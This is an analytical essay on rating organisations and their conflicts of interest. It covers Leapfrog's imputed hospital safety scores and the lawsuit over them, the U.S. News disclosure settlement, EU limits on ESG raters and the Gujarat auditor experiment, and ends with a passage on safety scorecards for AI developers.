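A rater might reasonably suspect that a hospital with good results would want to show them. Two economists formalised this reasoning in 1981, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose each hospital knows its own quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and can reveal it for free but cannot lie about it. If patients assume that a silent hospital is average, at 0.5, every hospital above 0.5 gains by revealing its quality. The hospitals that stay silent now average 0.25, so those above 0.25 reveal theirs too, and the average of the rest falls to 0.125. This continues until only the worst hospital has nothing to gain by revealing its quality, so patients can assume that a silent hospital has a quality of 0.

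The conclusion changes if revealing quality costs something. Let the cost be 0.1, in the same units as quality, and let *t* be the quality of a hospital that gains equally from speaking and staying silent. If it speaks, it gets *t* − 0.1. If it stays silent, patients assume that it is like the average hospital between 0 and *t*, which is *t*/2. So

*t* − 0.1 = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 0.2.

Hospitals with quality below 0.2 stay silent, and their average quality is 0.1. Silence is still a sign of low quality, but a rater that assumed a score of zero would underrate nearly all of them.

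The most accurate single score to assume here for hospitals that don't participate is 0.1, their average. Assuming zero would underrate them by 0.1 on average, and assuming the lowest participant's score, 0.2, would overrate them by the same amount. Assuming the participants' average, 0.6, would overrate them by 0.5.

The score a rater assumes for hospitals that refuse to answer also affects which hospitals refuse, if patients take that score at face value. If hospitals that refuse are given the participants' average, only hospitals well above that average have a reason to answer. As the others leave, the average rises and more hospitals leave, until none answer. If hospitals that refuse are given a zero, every hospital above 0.1 answers. Participation is then 90 percent instead of 80, and the hospitals that still refuse average 0.05, which is close to the zero they are given. This is a good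 argument for giving low scores to hospitals that refuse.

But hospitals also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose that one hospital in five is too busy to answer, whatever its quality, and that the rest weigh the cost as before. The average quality of the silent hospitals is now

(0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *t* × *t*/2) ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × *t*),

and a hospital that is free to choose speaks if its quality exceeds this average by more than 0.1. Solving for *t* gives about 0.42, and the silent hospitals average about 0.32, three times as high as before. Some mediocre hospitals can now hide among the busy ones. A zero would be badly wrong for most of them.

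The argument also holds only if hospitals report honestly and patients notice which hospitals have not reported. A rater that wants to treat a refusal to report as evidence of poor quality therefore needs to know why organisations refuse and how well they perform when someone measures them.

### Leapfrog's new rule for missing answers

Until autumn 2024, Leapfrog assigned average scores to hospitals that skipped its survey and had no recent score to fall back on. It then switched to assigning them the lowest score of any participant, so that poorly performing hospitals would not benefit from their competitors' good results. For intensive care staffing, Leapfrog had already been assigning a low score.

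| Measure | Score assigned, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Electronic prescribing that catches errors | 15 |
| Scanning bar codes when giving drugs | 25 |
| Specialist doctors in intensive care | 5 |
| Hand hygiene | 15 |

Together these come to 60 points out of 400, and no participant had that total. Under its rule, Leapfrog treated a hospital that refused the survey as the worst at everything, even though a hospital could be the worst in the country at hand washing and still have good software.

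Five hospitals in Palm Beach County, Florida, all owned by the for-profit chain Tenet Healthcare, stopped answering the survey during the COVID-19 pandemic. In spring 2024 three of them had a "C" and two had a "D". The judge's text and table give different autumn grades for two of the hospitals, but in both versions the grades of at least four hospitals fell. By spring 2025 three had an "F" and two had a "D".

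The hospitals sued Leapfrog on 30 April 2025. Palm Beach Health Network (2025), the Tenet group that runs them, claimed that Leapfrog gave passing grades only to hospitals that "either pay or supply free data". Judge Donald Middlebrooks refused to dismiss the case that July, as Bloomberg Law's *Hospital Grading Group Fails to Shake Deceptive Practices Suit* (2025) reported. In August the hospitals dropped their claim for damages and asked only for an injunction. After a five-day trial without a jury, Middlebrooks ruled for them on 6 March 2026.

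### What the judge found

Middlebrooks concluded that Leapfrog had broken Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. His order concerns Leapfrog's use of low scores to make hospitals supply data, and what it told patients about those scores. The order contains no finding that hospitals bought their grades.

The best evidence of motive came from Leapfrog's own people. Its chief executive, Leah Binder, had written that assigning the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". Patrick Romano, a member of its expert panel, called one proposal a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation" and said that if Leapfrog wanted to penalise these hospitals, it should do so openly. The panel never voted on the change. When a colleague at a non-participating hospital called the new rule "blackmail", a panel member replied that it was "a simple business decision".

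Leapfrog also sold data. In 2022 insurers and other groups signed contracts with it for between $7,500 and $252,607. An internal document recommended raising participation so that buyers would see the data as "the most complete data set", which would help Leapfrog defend its prices. Middlebrooks did not object to the sale of data, but he thought that the pursuit of revenue had made the grades less accurate. The document shows that Leapfrog knew it could earn more if more hospitals participated, but not that this was the main reason for the new rule, since a nonprofit that wants safer hospitals would also want more of them to participate.

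Leapfrog defended the low scores by citing non-response bias, the tendency of those who do not answer a survey to differ from those who do. One employee had written that "we have to assume at some point" that hospitals that did not report probably performed poorly. Middlebrooks dismissed this argument as "a certain hubris". He found that Leapfrog had done no analysis to test it and that the work of completing the survey was enough to explain why hospitals refused. Binder herself estimated that this work took two weeks of staff time.

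He was right to ask for evidence, but he went too far if he meant that a hospital's decision not to answer the survey is no evidence at all. Two weeks of staff time may well deter a hospital that expects a "C", but it is a small burden for one that expects an "A". For these five hospitals, however, not answering is weak evidence, because they had the same owner and stopped answering in the same period. When they last took the survey, in 2021, they scored 370 out of 400 on the four measures, slightly above the average participant in 2025. That score was old by 2024, but it was still some evidence of how they performed.

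Leapfrog could learn more about hospitals that refuse to participate by comparing the scores of those that later joined with the scores of other participants. Participation was 64 percent in 2023, and the order describes a rise from 73 to 79 percent after the new rule. If the newcomers scored about as well as the others, their earlier refusal was little evidence of poor quality. If they scored much worse, Leapfrog was right to doubt hospitals that refuse, especially since the worst of them probably still do.

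The judge's argument that Leapfrog was deceptive is stronger than his dismissal of non-response bias. Leapfrog told patients on its website that the grade reflected "how well a hospital does on safety", not whether the hospital had completed the survey. It also described the method as peer-reviewed, which was untrue. A footnote disclosed that Leapfrog had assigned a score "to reflect the lack of information available", but a marketing professor who testified for the hospitals needed 23 clicks to reach it. Only about 3 percent of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document explaining the method, and the relevant passage was on page 16.

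Leapfrog also used a grant from Google to buy advertisements that showed the failing grades to local people who searched for these hospitals. At West Boca Medical Center, walk-in visits to the emergency department fell by about 15 percent from 2024 to 2025, while arrivals by ambulance fell by only 3 percent. Ambulance patients usually do not choose their hospital, so the comparison suggests that the grade drove people away. But the figures came from the hospital's chief executive, and a new clinic nearby could produce the same pattern. One patient with an open fracture left against medical advice after his daughter read the Leapfrog grade. Few patients look up ratings, but a failing grade can evidently matter a lot to those who do.

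The injunction bars Leapfrog from grading the five hospitals under its current method or any similar one that fills in missing data, scores them differently from participants, or lowers their grades because they did not supply data. Leapfrog also had to remove the five hospitals' grades from three rounds and tell everyone who had paid to license grades from those rounds that the court had found them deceptive and unfair.

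### Leapfrog's defence

The Leapfrog Group emphasises that hospitals can take the survey for free. This rules out the crudest version of the hospitals' complaint, that they have to pay Leapfrog for a good grade, although they still have to pay their staff for the time. Leapfrog also states that more than 400 hospitals skipped the survey in spring 2025 and still earned better grades than the five that sued. That is hard to reconcile with the judge's remark that the new rule made it "almost impossible" for hospitals that skipped the survey to pass. However, some of the 400 may have avoided the lowest scores because they had a recent survey score that Leapfrog could still use. According to an email from one of Leapfrog's scientific advisers, two hospitals that received the lowest scores still got an "A", compared with 902 that had taken the survey.

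Leapfrog's best reply is that the five hospitals would have had poor grades under either method. When its expert, Mark Rule, removed the four assigned scores and spread their weight over the measures for which Leapfrog had data, the hospitals' poor results did not change. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder*, issued two days after the ruling, Binder (2026) accused the judge of focusing on one nuance of the method while ignoring "a mountain of evidence" that these hospitals were harming patients.

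In a different calculation, Sean Nicholson, an economist who testified for the hospitals, gave them the average participant's score on all seven process measures that only the survey could supply, and their grades improved. An analysis by the hospitals' quality director also suggested that they could have received "C"s. Middlebrooks found that the evidence did not settle the question.

Rule and Nicholson could both be right, because they answered different questions. Rule showed how the hospitals did on the public data. Nicholson showed what would have happened if they had taken the survey and done as well as everyone else, but nobody knows whether they would have done that well. Rule's calculation seems more useful to a patient, because it does not depend on a guess about the missing measures. If he did it correctly, the grades were roughly accurate as a warning to patients, although some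 of the reasons behind them were wrong.

Middlebrooks rejected Rule's calculation because Leapfrog does not grade a hospital that lacks more than six measures, and without the assigned scores these hospitals lacked seven. This is a fair point about Leapfrog's consistency, but it also shows how much Leapfrog depended on imputation to grade hospitals that its rule would otherwise have excluded. Moreover, Leapfrog chose the limit of six, and the public data could still show that a hospital was unsafe.

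A rater can fairly grade an organisation that has refused to cooperate, provided that it has evidence and is honest about what is missing. The judge also compared the five hospitals to a student who receives an "F" in a class he never joined. That reasoning would count equally against Healthgrades and U.S. News, which grade hospitals that never asked for it, and against restaurant critics, who don't need the chef's permission.

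### The appeal and the ungraded hospitals

In June 2026 Middlebrooks, the trial judge, refused to reconsider his ruling. Leapfrog's appeal was before the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, and was still pending in late November. A WUSF headline from June, *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026), gave the mistaken impression that Leapfrog had lost that appeal.

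Leapfrog filed its opening brief there on 10 September. According to WUSF's *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades* (2026), it argues that its grades are opinions, protected as free speech by the First Amendment, and not "irrefutable, objective scientific fact". It also argues that even if the grades count as statements of fact, the hospitals had to prove malice, meaning that Leapfrog published them in reckless disregard of the truth, and did not prove it.

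Leapfrog's defence that its ratings are opinions is plausible for the letter grade, because combining 22 measures into one letter requires judgement about, for example, how much hand washing should count relative to infections. The defence works less well for a hand hygiene score of 15 out of 100 given to a hospital whose hand hygiene Leapfrog has not measured. It also fits poorly with Leapfrog's advice to patients that "we know 'A' hospitals do a better job at preventing errors". To argue malice, the hospitals can cite a Leapfrog manager's testimony that the assigned scores were "mathematically arbitrary". Leapfrog can answer that it sincerely believed that hospitals that did not respond were worse.

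In 2019 another Florida hospital system, NCH Healthcare, asked a court to stop Leapfrog from publishing its grade. The court refused, and NCH dropped the case, according to The Leapfrog Group. Large news organisations have now taken Leapfrog's side in the appeal, warning of consequences for free speech and the press, as Law360's *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute* reported on 29 September. News organisations have an interest in the outcome because they publish their own rankings and reviews, but their concern is reasonable. If a business can sue over any debatable step in a rater's method, raters will be gentlest with the businesses that have the most money for lawyers. STAT (2026) found that some experts on hospital safety fully supported Leapfrog while others wanted it to do better.

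The legal costs alone could make a rater cautious. The five hospitals have asked Leapfrog to pay $10.5 million in legal fees, more than the total revenue in its latest tax return. Leapfrog called the request "grotesquely inflated" and premature, according to Law360's *Good Samaritan Medical Center, Inc. et al v. The Leapfrog Group*. Middlebrooks put the request on hold until Leapfrog exhausts its appeals.

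Leapfrog went further than the injunction required and stopped grading all roughly 450 hospitals that had not taken part, explaining that its grades are a national programme. Palm Beach Health Network took this as an admission that Leapfrog could not grade such hospitals accurately, but a wish to avoid similar lawsuits would explain it equally well.

The change has made refusal much more attractive, because a hospital that expects a "D" can now skip the survey and receive no grade. In autumn 2026 about 29 percent of the hospitals that Leapfrog graded got a "C" or worse, compared with about 43 percent in spring 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from leaving out the hospitals that refused, though hospitals may also have become safer. If hospitals with poor results now leave the survey, the published grades will improve again even if no hospital becomes safer.

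### Florida's lawsuit

In November 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Leapfrog and Binder in a state court. He makes many of the same claims as the hospitals did in their case, and adds financial allegations that no court has yet tested.

According to Gay, Uthmeier alleges that Binder adopted the new rule in 2024 when Leapfrog faced falling participation and a projected revenue shortfall of about $540,000. That would be around 6 percent of the revenue in its latest tax return. He claims that while Leapfrog was introducing the rule, Binder asked the board committee that sets her pay to make revenue a criterion for her bonus. The complaint quotes a programme manager as writing that Binder "wanted us to make it sound like the expert panel approved it". According to the complaint, sales of accolade licences then reached a record in fiscal year 2025.

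The claim that the new rule increased accolade sales needs an explanation, because Leapfrog sells licences to hospitals with good grades and the rule produced bad ones. The rule could have pushed hospitals into the survey, where some earned an "A" and paid to advertise it. It could also have made an "A" look more exclusive. But sales could instead have risen because Leapfrog raised its prices or hired a better sales agency, and a record year after the change does not establish the cause.

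Uthmeier also credits the new rule with raising participation from 64 to 79 percent. According to Middlebrooks, participation rose from 73 to 79 percent after the change, so the larger increase may include hospitals that had already decided to join. Some hospitals that joined later also had other reasons. Romano testified that his hospital, at the University of California, Davis, stayed in the survey because of "peer pressure" from the university's other hospitals.

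If the allegation about Binder's bonus is true, the person who chose the rule had a personal stake in the revenue. That would be important evidence of a conflict of interest, but it would not show that the grades were wrong. According to Vasquez, Uthmeier wants the court to stop Leapfrog from misdescribing its methods and to order corrective notices and repayments to hospitals, insurers, donors and consumers.

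### Penalty, estimate or threat

When a hospital doesn't answer a rater's questions, the rater can give it a low score as a penalty for secrecy, as an estimate of its quality, or as a threat to make it answer. A "D" could mean any of these, and the rater has to tell people something different in each case.

If the low score is a penalty, the rater should print the deduction beside the grade. An honest label might read: "This hospital earns a C on public data. We lowered it to a D because it did not answer our survey." Patients could then decide whether to count the deduction, depending on whether they care about openness or only about infections. Romano recommended something similar when he told Leapfrog to penalise hospitals in a "clear and unmistakable manner".

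If the score is an estimate, the rater has to state which values it assumed, what evidence it used and how far off it could be. For example, it could write, "We have no data on hand hygiene here. Hospitals that used to refuse our survey averaged 70 when they first answered, so we assumed 70." The 70 is invented, but a rater could calculate a real figure. The rater would also have to publish a generous estimate when the evidence supported one, even if that gave hospitals less reason to answer, because a number adjusted for its effect on participation is not an estimate.

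A rater that depends on cooperation can threaten a hospital before the deadline by saying, "Answer by 30 June, or we will give you 15 out of 100." The threat can work without patients knowing about it, but it works better if they mistake the 15 for a measurement, because they will then avoid the hospital. This gives the rater a reason to keep its explanation of the score vague. If the rater carries out the threat, patients can recognise the 15 as an ordinary penalty only if it is labelled as one, and are otherwise misled about the hospital's safety.

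In its footnote about a "lack of information", Leapfrog came close to describing a penalty, but its website presented the grade as a judgement of safety, and Binder's email described an incentive. A plain explanation next to the letter grade would have removed much of the deception, but it would not have resolved the judge's objection to coercion.

For the five hospitals, the injunction seems to rule out all these approaches, however clearly Leapfrog labels them. It forbids deductions and assumed values, even if the estimates are good. It also forbids different weights, so Leapfrog could not grade these hospitals on public data alone while using the survey for everyone else. It could probably grade them only by ignoring the survey for every hospital in the country, and patients would then lose the information on hand hygiene and prescribing errors that the survey was created to collect.

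## Disclosure, separation of businesses and changing who pays

Most attempts to deal with raters' commercial ties rely on disclosure, in the hope that readers can protect themselves once they know who pays. Other reformers doubt this and would ban raters from selling certain services, or stop the organisations being rated from choosing and paying their raters.

### The American rule on endorsements

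The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the American ban on deceptive business practices. It has no rule written for hospital rankings, but it has one for endorsements (16 C.F.R. 255.5). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), a connection between an endorser and a seller must be disclosed clearly and conspicuously if it might affect how much weight people give the endorsement and they would not reasonably expect the connection. Under the FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), an online disclosure must be unavoidable to meet this standard, so an influencer who hides a payment behind a link marked "more" has not disclosed it.

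A badge on a hospital's billboard seems to fit the rule. Under the Guides, an organisation's name or seal can be an endorsement, and the term "product" includes services and companies. In one of their examples, a film critic's review is not an endorsement, but an excerpt becomes one when the film's producer puts it in an advertisement. By the same reasoning, a U.S. News ranking becomes an endorsement when a hospital displays the badge on a billboard. The fee for the badge is a connection that patients may well not expect.

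A hospital could reply that the fee only bought permission to quote an opinion U.S. News had already published. No court seems to have decided the point. The Guides are only the FTC's interpretation of a broader law, so the agency would still have to show that the advertisement was deceptive.

Disclosure is the wrong remedy when companies can buy the rating itself. The Code of Federal Regulations gives an example of a misleading ranking method, in which a website ranks headphones higher because of its relationship with their sellers. The Federal Trade Commission settled a case with LendEDU, a website that compared financial products, after alleging that the site gave higher rankings to companies that paid while claiming that advertisers' payments did not affect its information.

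### San Francisco's case against U.S. News

David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, tried to apply the endorsement rule to the hospital rankings themselves. In a letter of 20 June 2023, he told U.S. News that it appeared to be breaking the FTC's rules by not disclosing which ranked hospitals paid it. He asked for a list of them, for answers about its methods, and for evidence that it was "the global authority in hospital rankings". He also mentioned a "perplexing" disclaimer on the company's website that the company did not recommend or endorse information found there.

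The letter also raised a conflict of interest that didn't involve payments from hospitals. Chiu understood that U.S. News surveyed only doctors who used Doximity, an online network for physicians, and that U.S. News appeared to own part of Doximity. If so, U.S. News could profit when its rankings gave doctors a reason to join the network.

U.S. News replied in July that the request infringed its freedom of expression, and it supplied none of the information about payments. In January 2024 the city sent the company's lawyer two subpoenas with a letter, *Investigation of U.S. News & World Report Hospital Ranking Advertising Representations* (Holtzman, 2024). The city demanded the name of every hospital that had paid U.S. News since January 2020 and the amount each had paid for badges, data, advertising or a "Featured Hospital" listing. It also asked for any policies on taking money from hospitals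 that U.S. News might rank.

U.S. News sued the city on 23 January, the day before its answers were due, citing the First Amendment and a California law that protects journalists from having to hand over their material. According to Local News Matters, the company argued that it keeps its editors separate from its sales staff and that higher rankings "cannot be bought at any sum". It compared its badges to the "Best Of" issues of local newspapers, whose sales departments also approach the winners. The comparison is fair, but it shows only that the conflict is common, and readers have much less to lose by trusting a newspaper's choice of restaurant.

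Press groups supported U.S. News, and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued in *U.S. News & World Report v. Chiu* (2024) that officials could use consumer protection law to punish a news outlet for editorial choices they dislike. This objection is stronger against the city's questions about claims and methods than its questions about money, because a government that demands reasons for an editor's weights comes much closer to supervising the editor than one that asks who paid. Of the 14 written questions, six were about money from hospitals and one was about Doximity. The other seven asked U.S. News to justify its claims and methods, including why it gave cystic fibrosis 19 times the weight of sickle cell disease in ranking children's hospitals.

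In *U.S. News & World Report, L.P. v. David Chiu* (2024), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the suit as premature on 7 May 2024, without deciding whether the subpoenas were lawful. U.S. News faced no penalty for ignoring the subpoenas unless the city first persuaded a state court to enforce them, and U.S. News could raise its objections there. Orrick also granted the city's motion under California's law against suits that chill public participation. U.S. News therefore had to pay the city's costs for that motion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's Office's *Federal court dismisses U.S. News and World Report's baseless lawsuit* (2024). U.S. News appealed, and the News/Media Alliance (2024), a publishers' association, joined a brief supporting it.

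### What U.S. News agreed to disclose

The two sides settled on 25 April 2025, and the city announced the agreement that September. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office's *City Attorney reaches settlement with U.S. News & World Report* (2025) describes two disclosures:

- a notice on the Best Hospitals home page and on the pages that list ranked hospitals, stating that U.S. News may earn revenue from some hospitals;
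- a linked page that describes the company's revenue model, including the ways in which hospitals may pay it.

U.S. News had 30 days to add them. It also agreed to publish an article by Chiu criticising its methods, which appeared in late August.

Chiu had asked for a list of payers but obtained only a general notice. The city's own account of the settlement mentions no names or amounts. Some press reports made the settlement sound stronger than that. SFist reported that U.S. News would start disclosing which hospitals pay, and described them as paying "for rankings", which nobody has shown. *San Francisco City Attorney Settles Hospital Rankings Dispute With Publisher* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that the company would disclose payments from ranked hospitals.

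The notice is the same for a hospital that spent $42,000 on a badge and one that spent nothing, so a patient comparing the two still can't tell whether either paid. It also appears only on the U.S. News website, while most patients see the badge in hospitals' advertisements, where the FTC's film critic example suggests that disclosure matters most.

Disclosing which hospitals buy badges and how much they pay would be more useful to researchers than to patients. Baghai and Becker could study the consulting clients of Indian credit rating agencies only because the regulator made the agencies disclose them. A list of badge buyers would allow a similar study of hospitals, which the general notice does not.

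### An experiment in which disclosure made advice worse

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked students to estimate the value of coins in jars. The estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but they saw each jar only briefly and from a distance. Each estimator received advice from another student who had a better look.

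Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. Others earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in half of those cases the estimator was told about this incentive.

| How the adviser was paid | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| For an accurate guess | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| For a high guess, undisclosed | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| For a high guess, disclosed | $24.16 | $18.14 |

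Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, by about $6 instead of $3.35. But their advisers had raised the advice by $4, so their guesses still went up. Estimators earned less with disclosure than without it, and their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher advice. Advisers who expect the estimator to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate, and advisers may also feel free to exaggerate once the estimator has been warned.

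The experiment is a poor model of a hospital rater in some ways. The students had no reputation to protect, and an adviser could name any figure, whereas a rater with a published formula can't simply add four points to a hospital's score. The advisers also couldn't avoid their conflict of interest. In later experiments, reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who had to disclose conflicts were more likely to avoid them. A rater that had to print its badge income beside every ranking might give up that income to avoid the embarrassment.

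The students, though, knew exactly how their own adviser was paid, and they still did not discount the advice enough. A patient who reads that U.S. News may earn revenue from some hospitals knows much less. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that such a general notice will help patients choose, but it doesn't show that the notice will make U.S. News less accurate.

### What the European Union forbids ESG raters to sell

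The European Union has gone beyond disclosure for companies that sell ESG ratings. Under Regulation 2024/3005, which began to apply on 2 July 2026, an ESG rater may not also provide consulting to investors or companies, issue credit ratings, or audit accounts. It may offer investment services, banking, insurance, and benchmarks such as stock indices if it has adequate safeguards.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) authorises and supervises the raters. Those already active in the EU had until 2 November 2026 to apply, so most are probably still in the early stages of supervision. It is too soon to measure whether the ban makes ratings more accurate.

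The ban addresses the conflict of interest in one company both rating and advising. It removes any reason for that company to give a low grade in order to sell help, or to protect a consulting client from a downgrade. But it applies only to the legal entity that issues the ratings, so another company in the same group may still sell the forbidden services.

This gap is serious because the best evidence of bias in ESG ratings, from the acquisitions by Moody's and S&P in 2019, concerns companies under common ownership. MSCI, which also sells indices, already issues ESG ratings through a subsidiary. Raters in the EU also have general duties to manage conflicts of interest, including those that come from their owners, but the effect of these duties will depend largely on how strictly ESMA enforces them.

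Separation inside a company is weaker still. American rules forbid sales considerations from influencing credit analysts. The rules did not stop S&P's sales staff from trying to influence a rating in 2017, but they did let the SEC bring charges without proving that the rating was wrong. In 2018 India's securities regulator ordered credit rating agencies to move most of their other businesses into separate firms, but there seems to be no study of whether their ratings changed.

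### Hospital accreditors that also consult

The American proposal closest to hospital ratings concerns accreditors such as the Joint Commission, which inspect hospitals for a fee. Medicare generally accepts their approval instead of sending government inspectors. Some accreditors or their affiliates also sell advice on how to pass the inspections. The Joint Commission has a consulting affiliate, Joint Commission Resources, and says a firewall keeps the affiliate's work away from its inspectors.

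In February 2024 the agency that runs Medicare proposed barring accreditors from selling consulting to a hospital before its first inspection, in the 12 months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule. The agency normally has three years to finalise a proposal, which would run out in February 2027.

Even if Medicare adopted the rule, accreditors could still sell advice to hospitals they inspect. Repeat inspections usually come about every three years, so a hospital could buy advice for the first two years and then stop. The accreditor would still know that a good customer might return after the inspection. The rule is better suited to preventing last-minute coaching than to removing that incentive.

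The agency supported its case partly with examples of serious problems that state inspectors found and accreditors had missed. These examples are good evidence of poor inspections, but they don't show that accreditors were more lenient with consulting clients. Comparing these clients with similar hospitals that bought no advice would be more informative. The proposal also would not apply to Healthgrades or Premier, because Medicare does not rely on their awards.

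### Random assignment of auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence for changing who pays comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, a state in western India. Large industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, much as an issuer does with a credit rating agency.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In one group, plants went on hiring their own auditors. The other group had new rules for two years:

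- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements without warning the auditors.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeated ones earned more.

Under the old system, auditors hired by the plants reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). When the engineers measured emissions themselves, they found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if they were choosing numbers that let the plants pass.

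Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked in both groups during the same period were more honest at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the worst polluters. The regulator later adopted random assignment more widely.

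This is stronger evidence than any of the studies of ratings, because the plants that got the new rules were chosen at random. Strong companies could not choose their group, as they could when deciding whether to buy advice from Indian credit agencies. The engineers' measurements also gave the researchers values close to the true ones.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new rules together, so their results don't show how much each contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund removes their reason to please the plant, but an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still invent readings without visiting. The repeated measurements would catch that. Those measurements might have worked reasonably well without the central fund, if auditors feared losing their licences. A reformer who copies only the central fund, because it is the easiest part to arrange, can't count on the same results.

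A hospital rater could adopt something like the fund. Leapfrog sells licences worth about $4 million a year and grades nearly 3,000 hospitals, so charging each hospital about $1,350 would replace that income. Leapfrog would then earn the same amount however many "A"s it gave. Collecting the money would be difficult, because a hospital with a "D" would be unlikely to pay voluntarily. Employers, insurers or the government could pay instead, as the government already does for Medicare's star ratings. Someone would still have to re-check the data, which is harder for deaths after surgery than for chimney emissions.

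### Assigning credit agencies to issuers

Congress came close to trying random assignment for credit ratings. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democratic senator, to create a board that would choose which agency gave each new structured security, such as a CDO, its first rating. The issuer would still have paid the fee but could not have chosen the agency.

The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea and adopt it unless another system would serve investors better. The SEC published a report in 2012 and held a public discussion in 2013, but never set up a board.

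Having a board assign the rating agency would deal directly with ratings shopping. In the earlier example with three honest agencies, if the board picked one at random and published its score, the average would fall from 76.7 to the 70 points the bond deserved. The issuer could still buy more ratings afterwards, but investors would see the assigned one beside them.

When a board assigns the agency, the agency gets its fee even if it rates honestly, so it gains nothing by inflating the rating. But if the board assigns work purely by chance, the agency also has little reason to be careful, because it will get work next year even if its ratings are wrong.

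Under the Franken proposal, the board could address this by considering agencies' past accuracy when it assigned work. This would serve the same purpose as the repeated measurements in Gujarat, but much more slowly, because a bond may take years to default, while an engineer can re-measure a chimney the same month. In a boom, a careless agency can also look as accurate as a careful one. Agencies might copy each other's ratings so that none stood out as wrong. Critics also worried that investors would treat a rating from a government-appointed agency as government-approved.

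Assigning raters to hospitals would do little, because hospitals mostly can't choose who rates them, only which result to advertise. Requiring hospitals that advertise one grade to print all their current grades would come closer to what the Franken board was meant to do for bonds.

### Cooperation that money does not buy

These remedies all deal with money, but a rater can depend on the organisations it rates for more than money. If Leapfrog gave its badges away, sold no data and were funded by a government grant, it would still need hospitals to answer its survey, especially if the government judged it by its participation rate.

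Disclosure could address part of the problem if the rater labelled every score it had assumed, but it would not give the rater the missing figures. A ban on consulting has no effect on a rater that sells none. In Gujarat, the law required the plants to have audits, so their cooperation was not in question. If the plants had been free to refuse auditors, a fixed fee and a central fund would have done little to help the auditors.

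Another remedy is to require organisations to report data, so that rating businesses depend less on their cooperation. Medicare reduces the annual payment increase of hospitals that do not report certain quality measures, and hospitals must send it treatment records to be paid. Healthgrades can therefore rate hospitals that do not cooperate with it. But the treatment records mostly leave out younger patients and contain little about hand washing or whether software catches dangerous prescriptions. Unless a government requires hospitals to report such information, Leapfrog can get it only from hospitals willing to provide it, regardless of who funds Leapfrog.

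## Safety scorecards of AI developers

Outsiders cannot see much of what matters about an AI developer's safety work, such as what happens to an employee who reports a danger. Raters therefore depend on developers' cooperation, as Leapfrog depends on hospitals' answers. Raters also have their own backers and political aims, which can distort a rating even when no developer pays for it.

### Four scorecards

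The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine AI developers in July 2026. The institute is an American nonprofit, funded by donations, that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially those from AI. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents, news reports, other organisations' benchmarks and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts, mostly professors, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged these grades into a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores into an overall score, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. According to the index's two-page summary, the experts volunteered.

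SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, rates developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which a company says which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Because SaferAI works from published documents, a developer that has published a framework cannot avoid a rating by refusing to talk. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains, but its own panel assigns the grades. If both raters rank the same company's framework first, their opinions are therefore not fully independent.

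The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a research centre at Stanford University, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, for example about their training data or how people use their models. A developer's silence is less of a problem here than in a safety rating, because the index measures disclosure, so a zero for undisclosed training data is accurate.

The index still depends on developers' cooperation, and its data collection has changed with each edition. In 2023 the Stanford researchers searched for public information themselves, and ten developers averaged 37 points. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. Fourteen did so and averaged 58. Some of the rise came from information the reports made public for the first time, but developers that declined to take part also did not lower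 the average. In 2025 the researchers revised many of the questions and also scored some developers that had submitted nothing. The average fell to about 40. Because of these changes, the three averages do not reliably show how openness changed over time.

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit known for advising parents about films and apps, rates AI products for their risks to children. Its reviewers can test a chatbot by typing what a teenager might type, so they need little from the developer.

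### What silence costs a developer

The Future of Life Institute needs more from developers than the other three do. In April 2026 it emailed the nine companies a survey of 34 questions, 16 of them about how employees can report wrongdoing and what protects whistleblowers. Companies could skip questions, and the institute warned them that it would publish their answers in full.

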